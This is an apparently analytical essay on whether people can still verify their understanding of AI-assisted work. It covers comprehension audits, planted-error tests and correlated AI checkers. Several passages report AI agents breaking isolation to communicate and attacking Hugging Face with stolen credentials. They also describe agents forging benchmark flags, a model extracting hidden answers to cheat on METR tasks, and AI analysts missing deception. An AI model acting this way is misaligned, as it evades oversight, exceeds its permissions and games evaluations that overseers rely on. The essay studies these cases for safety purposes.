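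Good teaching would reverse erosion but would not reduce masking. Suppose a better assistant raises the share of engineers who understand the system from 60% to 80%, but can still get 80% of the others through the test. An engineer who passes then has an 83% chance of understanding the system, only slightly higher than the 80% chance before the test. The laboratory would need some other way to find out that 80% of its engineers understand the system, and an engineer who had ignored the teaching would still pass most of the time. For the same reason, the colleague at the meeting couldn't tell from a correct answer whether the researcher had used her agent as a tutor or as a substitute.

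### From learners to people who build AI

None of these experiments tested researchers at frontier laboratories. Most participants were students, or adults recruited for tasks such as fractions and puzzles. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial are the closest match. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, though there were few people at each level.

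All of these developers were still new to the library. People who already understand a system may lose little by having an assistant do routine work on it. Fan distinguishes people who are using an ability they already have from people who are still forming it, and notes that the same person can be in the first group for one subject and the second for another. A researcher with ten years' experience of graders is still new to the grader that an agent wrote last night. Her experience should help her ask the right questions about it, but she still has to learn how that particular program works. The experiments on learning are therefore more relevant to her than her seniority suggests.

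Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they tested, because writing a question to a chat assistant takes at least a little thought. Their prediction is plausible but untested. Accounts from people such as Selsam at OpenAI fit it, but nobody tested those people's understanding with a quiz.

Code reviews offer the closest measure of what people who build AI actually do. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed 2,135 open-source repositories (collections of code), with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes in each quarter they examined. Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% and 46% of the early-2024 rate, but this does not necessarily mean that reviewers now give the code less than half as much attention.

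But there is far more code to review. The median output of regular contributors rose by 183%, so if the number of comments had stayed the same, the rate per thousand lines would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. In the paper's monthly totals, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 770 for changes with traces of AI use and 600 for the others. Reviewers left about 1.45 comments on each change in early 2024 and about 1.1 in June 2026, for both kinds. Comments per change therefore fell by only about a quarter, and most of the fall per line comes from reviewers spreading a similar effort over longer changes.

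This explanation reflects better on the reviewers, but it does little to restore confidence in their understanding. Someone who spends the same half hour on twice as many lines will usually know less about each one. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, because a reviewer may read carefully and find nothing to say, or an automated reviewer may have caught the faults first. Bodkin and colleagues treat the comment rate as a reason to look more closely at a team, not as proof that its members don't understand their code.

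The measured share of AI-assisted changes is also a minimum. Traces of AI use appear in 17% of the changes people submitted in the second quarter of 2026, but many tools leave no trace, so AI must have written some of the changes counted as unassisted. This could explain why comments declined on both assisted and unassisted changes, but it also makes it hard to say how much of the decline AI caused. Changes in the sample add to the difficulty, because the number of human contributors roughly quadrupled over the same period and newer projects may have different habits. However, the decline was much the same in repositories that were active throughout.

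The share of changes from ordinary accounts that a person formally reviewed held steady, and even among these accounts' AI-marked changes it was 71% in June 2026. But among accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share fell from about half to 20%, though it fell much less in the repositories that were active throughout. A laboratory that checked only whether a person had reviewed each ordinary change would have seen almost no difference over two years, even though the average change grew by more than half.

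## Testing people without the assistance, or with errors planted in it

If an assistant can get people through a test whether or not they understand the subject, passing with its help isn't evidence that they understand. Step 4 of the argument is that testing them again without the assistant doesn't provide that evidence either.

Step 4 is hard to defend as a claim about tests in general, because unaided tests often reveal differences between people whose assisted work looked equally good. Shen and Tamkin's quiz did this with software developers. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a similar result for management consultants, who did data-science tasks better with GPT-4 but afterwards knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which practising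 patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it beat the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them scored either well or badly, perhaps because AI had sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

Unaided tests can also show that people have learned from using AI. Yao mentions a study of a call centre where the AI assistant sometimes went down. During the outages, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, so they had kept something they learned.

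None of these people were building AI systems, and their examiners knew the right answers. A laboratory would have to test people on work that is a few days old and that perhaps nobody has read in full.

### A minimum that people must keep

Lin and colleagues call their minimum level of understanding the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*, and they define it separately for each field, role and way of using AI. It is the least understanding that lets a person check an output for more than plausibility, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a case goes beyond safe limits and someone else should decide. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another, so an engineer who quickly spots wrong results but can't work out where they came from is below the threshold.

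For the researcher with the flat chart, this would mean noticing that the line can stay flat while refusals rise sharply, and working out from the counts how that happened. She would also have to see that a chart that counts refusals as honest answers is a poor basis for releasing a model.

To apply the threshold, an institution writes down what a person in a given role must still understand, how it will check this without live AI help, and what it would notice if that understanding were lost. Lin and colleagues suggest asking software engineers to diagnose a planted bug or trace the causes of a past incident. The warning sign is that debugging "collapses into re-delegation", meaning that engineers respond to a fault by handing it back to the AI.

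The checks would be periodic and light. If they showed that people were losing their understanding of the work, the institution would give them time to practise reconstructing it and have them state their own assumptions before seeing the AI's answer. If that didn't help, it would have to redesign the system, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone who could handle it.

Lin and colleagues give no units or pass mark for their threshold and no interval between checks, and they report no trial. They also claim that oversight collapses abruptly once understanding falls far enough, but they have no data to distinguish a collapse from a steady decline. The proposal doesn't really depend on this claim, because a laboratory could set a pass mark as universities do in subjects where knowledge varies smoothly.

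### An audit of one experiment

Bodkin and colleagues turn the general idea into a *comprehension audit*, a procedure that can stop work. The researcher's experiment shows how such an audit would go.

Auditors who are about as technically skilled as the staff work inside the laboratory for months, with access to its code and plans. They choose a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the laboratory's products or what it believes. Her experiment qualifies because it changed what the laboratory believes about its model. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, however much an agent did. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because the work is important or they see warning signs, such as a drop in review comments. After studying a contribution, they can decide not to question anyone about it as long as they record why, unless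 they drew it at random.

While the auditors read the code and prepare their questions, she doesn't know that they have chosen her experiment. They then tell the laboratory, which proposes who should attend the meeting, though the auditors can insist on anyone who had a material role. The meeting must follow soon enough that nobody can make up for a serious lack of understanding first, but Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days that is. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the work goes on hold until it does.

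The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. She can use tools, including AI assistants, to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose her answers. If she learned something only after she approved the result, she must say so, because the auditors want to know what she understood at the time. How much she has to know depends on the topic.

| Depth required | Topics | In the researcher's experiment |
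|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team worked | How the grader scores a refusal, and why |
| Familiarity | Main findings and their analysis | What the chart shows and which counts produced it |
| Limited | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | Why the model started refusing |

For topics in the last row, contributors don't have to know more than the industry in general does. For the other topics, at least one person in the room must be able to answer each important question. A colleague who knew the grader well could therefore help her pass the audit, which fits the view that a team can understand something that no single member does.

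The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. One critical gap is enough to fail. A team receives a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing the gap, if the gap is in a less important part or appeared because an expert left. After a fail, the laboratory must pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw what it has already released. Individuals face no discipline, and the result should not count against them in performance reviews.

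Contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. They or their managers can also appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to study. Any restrictions stay in force until the board decides.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which the AI model Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In the first, a team of five has a program, about 70% of it written by agents, that trains many variants of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says the program excludes any run that stops early. A colleague finds in the code that it instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be selected using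 scores for tests that were never run on it. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

In the second case, an engineer saw a benchmark score swing by six points, repeated the run with a new random seed on another machine, got a normal result and reported that one. The engineer can't justify excluding the first run when asked. This team passes, because the mistake counts as poor scientific judgement under the rules, made by someone who understands the work.

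Keeping auditors from grading everyone's science is sensible, but judgement and understanding are hard to separate here. Under the argument's definition, understanding includes finding faults, and the engineer missed a fault in the reasoning until an auditor pointed it out. A laboratory could pass every audit and still draw bad conclusions from its experiments.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that a fraction *f* of a laboratory's contributions would fail an audit, and that the auditors choose at random. One audit finds no failure with probability 1 − *f*. If the results are independent, *n* audits all find none with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so

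P(at least one failure found) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that 17 audits find at least one failure is 1 − 0.75^17, or just over 99%. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest number for three months.

Their figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only half, the laboratory has to replace *f* with *f*/2, which roughly doubles the number of audits needed.

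| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Audits for 99% if auditors recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 182 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 90 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 35 |

A run of passes is weaker evidence than it may seem from these figures. If 17 audits find nothing, the failure rate could still be about 16%, because at that rate all 17 would find nothing about 5% of the time (0.84^17 is about 0.05). So even if its auditors recognised every failure, a laboratory could be 95% confident only that at most about one contribution in six would fail. If they recognised half the failures, the limit would be about one in three.

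Auditing a small random sample will also miss most failures. If 100 of a laboratory's 400 contributions in a quarter would fail an audit, 17 random audits would find about four of them on average. The other 96 would go ahead unless the laboratory responded by searching more widely. Random audits can show whether staff generally understand their work, but they can't verify that anyone understands a contribution that wasn't audited. Before a major release, a laboratory would do better to audit the work that the release depends on.

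Wrongful failures also become more likely as audits accumulate. Suppose every team understands its work, but auditors wrongly fail 5% of the teams they question, perhaps because someone was nervous or was speaking a second language. In 17 audits, the chance of at least one wrongful failure is 1 − 0.95^17, or 58%. The appeal is important because each failure stops a release.

Bodkin and colleagues had not piloted the audits when they published the proposal. They suggest a trial in which two full-time auditors would carry out at least 22 audits over three months, without the power to stop anything. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's, not counting the auditors' introduction to the laboratory. The auditors would first grade separately and should agree on at least 90% of ratings. Agreement would not show that the ratings are correct, because a fluent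 speaker could fool both auditors.

If such a pilot found few gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed what they didn't understand. A laboratory could test the audits by including some people it knows don't understand the work. For example, a few engineers could spend one evening with an AI assistant studying an experiment they had never seen before, then answer the auditors' questions about it. If most of them passed, the other staff's passing results would be very weak evidence that they understood their own work. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so auditors may soon be able to work inside both companies. Neither commitment includes testing what the staff understand.

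### What a decision maker admits to not understanding

Comprehension audits question the people who did the work. The *Personal Understanding Statement* of Barrett and colleagues is for the person who makes a decision on the strength of it. She claims that her understanding is sufficient for that decision and supports the claim for four objects:

- the safety justification, meaning the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough
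- the system in its context, including the people and equipment around it
- the decision, including what it is for and what happens if it is wrong
- the choice of this decision over the alternatives

The last of these can invalidate the whole statement. A manager might fully understand whether a coding agent is safe to use without ever asking whether better training for programmers would meet the same need.

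For each object, she has to show the five capabilities described earlier: reasoning, explaining, predicting, challenging and revising. Barrett and colleagues devised tests to provide evidence of them. In one test, she explains the safety argument, unaided, to someone who doesn't know it, and passes if the listener can restate it. In another, an expert changes one assumption, and she writes down what she expects to follow before she sees the answer. In a third, she looks for two or three errors planted in an analysis, without knowing how many there are.

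The statement also records what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it. This register lists her understanding of each item as full, partial, limited to the item's role, or absent.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent. Four people worked on the case for 12 weeks, and each drafted the part of a statement about one object. The person who drafted the safety justification listed three gaps, including how well the controls on the agent actually performed, and conceded that the decision depended on all three. The same person was uneasy that the argument looked so complete, and wrote that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand something before they do.

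People who had built the case themselves therefore found gaps by having to write them down, which is encouraging. But a register contains only the gaps its author knows about, and the experiments on zippers suggest there are usually others. The tests are meant to find those other gaps, but Barrett and colleagues had not taken the tests they devised. For the safety justification, they had not yet devised a test of the ability to revise. It is not yet known how many decision makers would pass, or whether those who passed would make better decisions.

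### Contests that ban AI

Yao's study comes closer to a field test of step 4. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Anyone can join, and Codeforces can't enforce the ban on AI that it has had in its contests since September 2024. Yao linked 2,480 of these users to the lists of finalists in two other competitions, the International Collegiate Programming Contest for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Those finals normally take place in person under supervision, and contestants can't bring their own computers or get outside help.

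Yao couldn't see who used AI, so inferred it from how people practised. Someone who submits code written by an assistant will probably solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts overall and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three patterns into a score for each user.

After the release of ChatGPT, non-finalists with a score one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points, which is about 6% of the average gain of 300. The relationship was about six times as steep among people who began competing after mid-2021, when AI coding tools arrived, as among those who began before 2019. There was no clear relationship among finalists. At the university finals, newer-generation contestants whose practice had moved further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved more problems.

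In Yao's interpretation, the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep out people who let it replace practice and admit people who practise with it. If so, programmers from the two groups can have similar practice records, and a contest without AI can separate them, which is impossible according to step 4.

The evidence supports this account only weakly. Practice habits didn't change at a time that clearly matches the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so the score may partly measure something else. The difference between finalists and others is barely significant (p = 0.048). Finalists were also more likely to be excluded for practising too little, and when Yao loosened that requirement, higher scores went with smaller gains among finalists too. The result from the university finals rests on 80 observations, and each contestant's score is that of a team of three. Yao calls the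 contrast between the groups suggestive, which seems right.

Even a firm result would carry over to laboratories only in part, because contest problems have known solutions and contestants prepare for years for one kind of problem. The effect of expecting the test may carry over, though. Yao points out that the contests could simply select people who practise well, or people could practise well because they know a test without AI is coming. If the second explanation is right, announcing audits could improve understanding before any take place. Bodkin and colleagues also hope for this, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated aid more.

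### Pilots and reactor operators

Regulators examine pilots and nuclear reactor operators before letting them work, even though both jobs involve a great deal of automation. Bodkin and colleagues name these exams as precedents for a report that certifies what a person understands. The main difference they identify is that engineers designed aircraft and reactors on well-understood principles, so an examiner who simulates an engine failure already knows what a competent pilot should do. Nobody has a comparable account of why a large model behaves as it does.

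The difference matters less for questions with definite answers. What the grader does with a refusal is as definite as what a valve does when a pump stops, and an examiner can find out by reading the code or running it. Why the model began to refuse is harder to determine, and the three tiers of depth don't require contributors to explain it. An audit therefore resembles a licensing examination only for the parts of the work where examiners can find the right answers.

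A licence also covers a kind of machine that changes slowly. Even if a licence earned in January showed that the researcher understood graders in general, it would be little evidence that she understood a grader that an agent wrote last night. This is a good reason to audit particular pieces of work, although the audits would have to continue indefinitely.

### Errors planted in the assistance

A laboratory could also leave the assistant in place and plant an error in a summary, a program or an answer it produces. The examiner would keep a record of the error, and people would work as usual. Those who rely on the assistant without understanding the work will probably repeat the error, while those who understand the work may notice it, as Piotr did when the assistant claimed that 40% of answers hid a mistake.

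Experiments suggest that people often fail to notice when an AI's advice is wrong. Trattner describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave. In the first, correct advice from an AI made people about 25 percentage points more accurate, while incorrect advice made them about 15 points less accurate. So when the advice was incorrect, at least 15 in every 100 answers were wrong that would otherwise have been right. The share of the AI's errors that people missed must be higher if some of them would have been wrong anyway. According to Yao, the participants accepted the AI's suggestions with little scrutiny and felt more confident even after it had erred.

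Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bad AI advice. Yao also cites a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which incorrect AI advice led to more wrong diagnoses than no advice, among experienced radiologists as well as novice physicians. The radiologists presumably understood how to read a scan, so people can miss an error in something they understand if they trust the assistant or aren't paying attention.

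Catching a planted error is therefore much better evidence that someone understands a system than missing one is that they don't. Suppose that 60 of 100 engineers understand a system, and that they each have a 70% chance of catching a certain error, while the other 40 each have a 10% chance. Then 42 engineers who understand the system and 4 who don't will catch the error, so someone who catches it has a 91% chance of understanding the system. But 18 of the 54 who miss it, or one in three, also understand the system. The examiner can reduce this problem by planting several errors. If the errors were independent, an engineer who understood the system would miss three such errors in a row less than 3% of the time. The examiner must also include plenty of sound material and count false alarms, since an engineer who objects to everything will catch every error.

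The choice of error matters as well. Piotr could catch a wrong percentage, but not false counts that he had been working from. A planted error has to contradict something that a person who understands the work already knows or would naturally check. Otherwise the test only shows whether the person happened to look in the right file.

Masking can return if Dana has a second assistant, because she could paste the first one's answer into it and ask what is wrong. For many errors she would get a good reply. An examiner can forbid this, but then he has to supervise the test as closely as an unaided one. Alternatively, he can use errors that current models overlook. As models get better at finding faults, the errors they still overlook will be subtler, and people who understand the system will miss more of them too.

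Trattner distinguishes tasks that people can complete by copying a correct answer from tasks that they can't. If an assistant says that the evidence for a claim is insufficient, someone can repeat that verdict without reading the evidence, but she can't work out from the verdict alone which change to the study would make the evidence sufficient. The colleague at the meeting could similarly ask which change to the grading rule would make the chart rise. However, this test works only if the assistant provides nothing but a verdict, and the researcher's agent would answer the colleague's question as readily as it would give a verdict.

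Planted errors may be more useful for keeping people alert than for certifying that they understand. Trattner cites evidence that people who have experienced an automated aid's failures check its advice more than people who have only heard about them. In Trattner's own theory, people learn by doing this checking. The theory predicts that people who think an assistant is fallible will later judge better without it, even if they never saw it make a mistake, as long as they get correct explanations along the way. Trattner has so far tested this prediction only in simulations. If the prediction holds, planting errors would counter erosion as well as masking. A laboratory that planted errors in real work would have to reveal each one before anyone acted on it.

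### Cramming, coverage and independence

A team that hears about an audit in advance could use an assistant to learn the code it approved a month ago. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by giving short notice and looking for records of what people understood when they approved the code. But if the researcher studies the grader the day before and can then explain it, predict what it will do and find its faults, she does understand it by the time of the audit, and anyone deciding about a release that week can rely on her.

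Cramming makes audited work a less reliable guide to unaudited work, because teams that nobody audits have no reason to cram. If a quarter of teams don't understand their work, but half of those can learn enough to pass between the notice and the meeting, auditors see a failure rate of 12.5%. They then need 35 audits instead of 17, just as they would if they recognised only half the failures.

Memorised answers cover fewer questions than real learning does, so further questions can expose them. In the fictional case of the unfinished runs, the team lead explained the design well until an auditor asked what happened when a run stopped early. Hidden use of an assistant is harder to deal with. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, many of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. The programming finals keep assistants out by controlling the room, but a comprehension audit lets people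 use AI to find and display files. An assistant that finds the line where the grader handles refusals may well explain it on the same screen, so it would be safer if the auditor operated the tools.

Limited coverage is harder to fix. A contribution can consist of hundreds of changes, and 90 minutes is enough time to ask about only a few of them. The audits also don't examine the model's internals, so a laboratory could pass every one and still have nobody who knew why its model hides mistakes. Step 4 is correct that an unaided test doesn't help with that kind of understanding, but AI assistance isn't the reason, because no examiner has the answers with or without it.

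The auditors' independence is also in doubt. Internal auditors may feel pressure to let a planned release go ahead. External auditors may need the laboratory's money or its permission to return. Only a few laboratories are large enough to need such audits, so an auditor who offends one loses much of the market. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be mandatory audits by someone the laboratory doesn't choose. Even then, they leave the laboratory's own leaders to enforce the pause after a failure, while auditors check whether they comply. Accountants have long had this problem, which, unlike the one with the model's internals, has nothing to do with whether understanding can be verified.

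### A skill the job no longer uses

A defender of step 4 could accept all of this and still say that unaided tests measure the wrong thing. The researcher works with an agent all day, so testing her without it may show how well she would do work that is no longer part of her job. She could fail such a test and still be able to oversee experiments in practice.

This is a good objection to asking her to write a grader from memory, but Lin and colleagues don't propose that. They require only the understanding needed for oversight, such as what a program assumes and how it fails, and would not have developers memorise syntax. The researcher approved a result that depends on how the grader treats refusals. Knowing how it treats them is part of approving experiments, even for someone who will never write a grader again.

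Testing people without their AI agent is more open to objection when the test also takes away their files. People who understand a system often know where to find an answer without remembering it, so an examiner who forbids looking will fail some of them. An examiner can withhold the assistant's answers and still let people consult the files. The comprehension audit avoids the problem by letting contributors open the code and having auditors weigh how much effort an answer took against how hard the question was.

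If a person and their assistant count as one thinker, planting errors in the assistant's output is a fairer test than taking the assistant away, because it keeps the two together. Ordinary assistants make mistakes too, and planting one only means that the examiner knows in advance where it is. This answers a possible objection from defenders of the extended mind, that tampering with the assistant makes a different thinker.

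## When the examiners rely on AI too

An examiner who plants an error in an assistant's output already knows the right answer. For most other questions he has to find it, and the colleague at the meeting would probably start by asking the agent that built the experiment. According to step 5 of the argument, the people who set and grade checks of understanding now rely on AI too. If so, the researcher's answer and the answer key may come from the same source.

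Examiners relied on AI in one of the most serious investigations of 2026. Examiners who do this may still have an independent source of correct answers, depending on what they use the AI for and whether they can check any of its work another way.

### An investigation too large to read

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,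 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their findings and methods.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Most transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or about 50 hours of reading. They therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol look for patterns and pick out passages for people to inspect. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

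About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators used as their assistant, so the assistant was reading partly about other copies of itself. Nearly all the other agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated.

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made it sound too concerning, because the other agents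 on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change with future models.

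The investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Anyone who wanted to test how well the investigators understood the attack would need to go through the same 1,300 transcripts to write an answer key, and would presumably need AI agents to help too.

### An AI researcher and its AI judge

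In interpretability, one AI model can also explain how a network works while another grades the explanation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested this setup in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), using *circuits*, the groups of components in a model that together perform a particular task. In one task, a small model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Human researchers had already published accounts of what each component does in this task and five others.

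Haklay and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of components and asked it to work out what each one did. In each round, the agent read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose further experiments. For example, it could check which earlier words a component attended to, or replace the component's output with its output from a different sentence and see how the model's answer changed. The agent took an average of 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job.

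To score the explanations, Haklay and colleagues had GPT-5 match each one to the human account that fitted it best, out of those for that circuit. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the experts' account of the same component. By this measure the agent looked competitive with the experts, though it didn't consistently match them. A simpler system, in which Claude interpreted a fixed set of results without choosing any experiments, did about as well.

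A match was weaker evidence of good research than it seemed, because Claude had already memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for the Mary and John task without giving it any results, it listed individual components and their functions. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still got some components wrong. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised the published account. For other tasks, Claude could often guess a plausible answer.

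Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones to test whether Claude was using the experiments at all. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude wasn't just reciting from memory. With less noise, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude may have found the pattern despite the noise or because it may have fallen back on what it remembered. A good score on published circuits doesn't show that such an agent could explain a new model that nobody has written about, which is what a laboratory would want it to do.

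The human answer key had faults too. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but in 150 new examples, its strongest attention was there only 42% of the time. An agent could have lost marks for giving a more accurate description.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that requires neither an expert nor a judge. If two components do the same job, swapping their internal weights should leave the model's behaviour largely unchanged. The measure scores a grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when components are more interchangeable within groups than between them. For the Mary and John task in the model GPT-2 Small, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. In four of the five tasks they measured, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree better with the experts'.

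This is a useful way to avoid relying on one model to judge another. But it tests only which components belong together, so an agent that groups them correctly gets the same score even if it describes their function wrongly.

### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose the colleague asks an assistant how the researcher's grader treats refusals. To check that the assistant is reliable, he has a second model review its answer, but then he wonders whether the second model is. He can keep adding models, return to one he has already used, or accept something that doesn't depend on another model's output.

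Scientists faced this regress long before AI. Someone who checks one thermometer against another has to trust the second, until she puts both in melting ice, whose temperature is known. AI makes the problem harder because the checkers may have the same faults as the systems they check. In *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that has consistently learned an error in training will repeat it each time it is asked. They also cite evidence that models acting as judges favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves.

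If two checkers each miss a fraction *m* of errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If two examiners each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss the same error 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
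|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Adding more checkers may not help. A correlation of 0.5 between models' misses could arise if every model misses the same 53 of every 1,000 errors, perhaps because of similar training, and each also misses 5% of the rest at random. Each model then misses about 100 errors, and two together miss about 55. A third model reduces this to about 53, and adding more models doesn't reduce it further.

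He also can't use agreement to tell which pair of models is better. Suppose two models review 1,000 summaries, 100 of which contain an error, and never raise a false alarm. If their misses are independent, they disagree on an average of 18 summaries. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on an average of nine. The correlated pair agrees more often, even though it lets more errors through.

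Published accounts of the Hugging Face attack have a similar weakness, because agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the METR and Redwood assessment informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI also supplied the data for that assessment, though it separately hired outside advisers to validate key findings. The METR and Redwood investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't try to confirm it.

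Some procedures involve people only when models disagree. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for comparing models on questions that are becoming too hard for people to write or mark. One model writes a mathematical question and another answers it. The first model then either accepts the answer or points to a specific error, such as a step that doesn't follow. Other models judge the claimed error, and it goes to a person only if they aren't unanimous.

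In a trial with eight models, the judges unanimously upheld 566 complaints about answers and unanimously rejected 10. They sent 44 to people. The complaints may have been good, since the models had to criticise and revise their own work before submitting it. But if all the judges made the same mistake about a complaint, no person would have seen it. Nobody reviewed the 1,201 answers that the questioner had accepted, either.

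Marro and colleagues found that the models' rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators. This offers only limited reassurance, because people had decided at most 44 of the 1,897 results behind the rankings. A better test would have people judge a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

An examiner can measure how much two checkers' misses overlap by giving both the same 200 planted errors. If each misses 20, the number missed by both should be about two if their misses are independent, and about 11 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The result applies to natural errors only if the planted ones are similar enough to them.

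### Where the checking can stop

A formal proof is the clearest case in which a person doesn't have to trust the author. Proof assistants such as Lean use a small program called the kernel to check each step against fixed rules, and they accept a proof only if every step follows. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it comes from a mathematician or from a model that is trying to cheat.

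Marro and colleagues argue that tools and formal proofs still require human understanding. A person has to operate a tool correctly, interpret its output and trust its design, and as solutions get longer this eventually becomes too much work. They add that many tasks are hard to state formally and that the formal statement may be wrong. They also argue that having AI write the proofs doesn't solve the problem. If a proof is short, people could have checked it informally, and if it is too long to read, they have to trust the AI that wrote it.

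That last point is mistaken, at least about whether the proof is valid. The kernel checks a proof of a million steps as strictly as one of ten, and nobody has to read the proof. People have to trust the kernel and the computer it runs on, but both stay the same from one proof to the next, so people can examine and test them once and then use them for many proofs.

The objection about wrong statements is much stronger. Suppose the researcher's agent proves that the grader never marks a response as honest if it hides a mistake, and the kernel accepts the proof. But the definition of hiding a mistake covers only responses that attempt an answer, so no refusal counts as hiding one. The theorem is true, but she learns nothing from it about the 200 refusals behind the flat line on her chart. To see this, she has to read the definition and understand why it matters.

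This is still progress, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. But they can still be hard to understand. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did no better than guessing when they judged what a set of exact rules implied. Formal methods also don't cover the whole experiment. A proof could establish how the code counts refusals, but not whether an English sentence admits a mistake.

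An examiner can also settle a question by measuring an outcome instead of relying on another model's opinion, for example by running a model to see whether a prediction about it was right. But even an indisputable measurement may not mean what people think it means. In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent shows that it has broken into a program by submitting a secret string, the *flag*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right one without breaking in. They believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the flags.

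METR had the same difficulty in June, when it tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR (2026) reports that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. It found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. To tell whether a model cheated to get its score, an evaluator must therefore check how it completed the tasks, which usually means reading long transcripts, probably with AI help.

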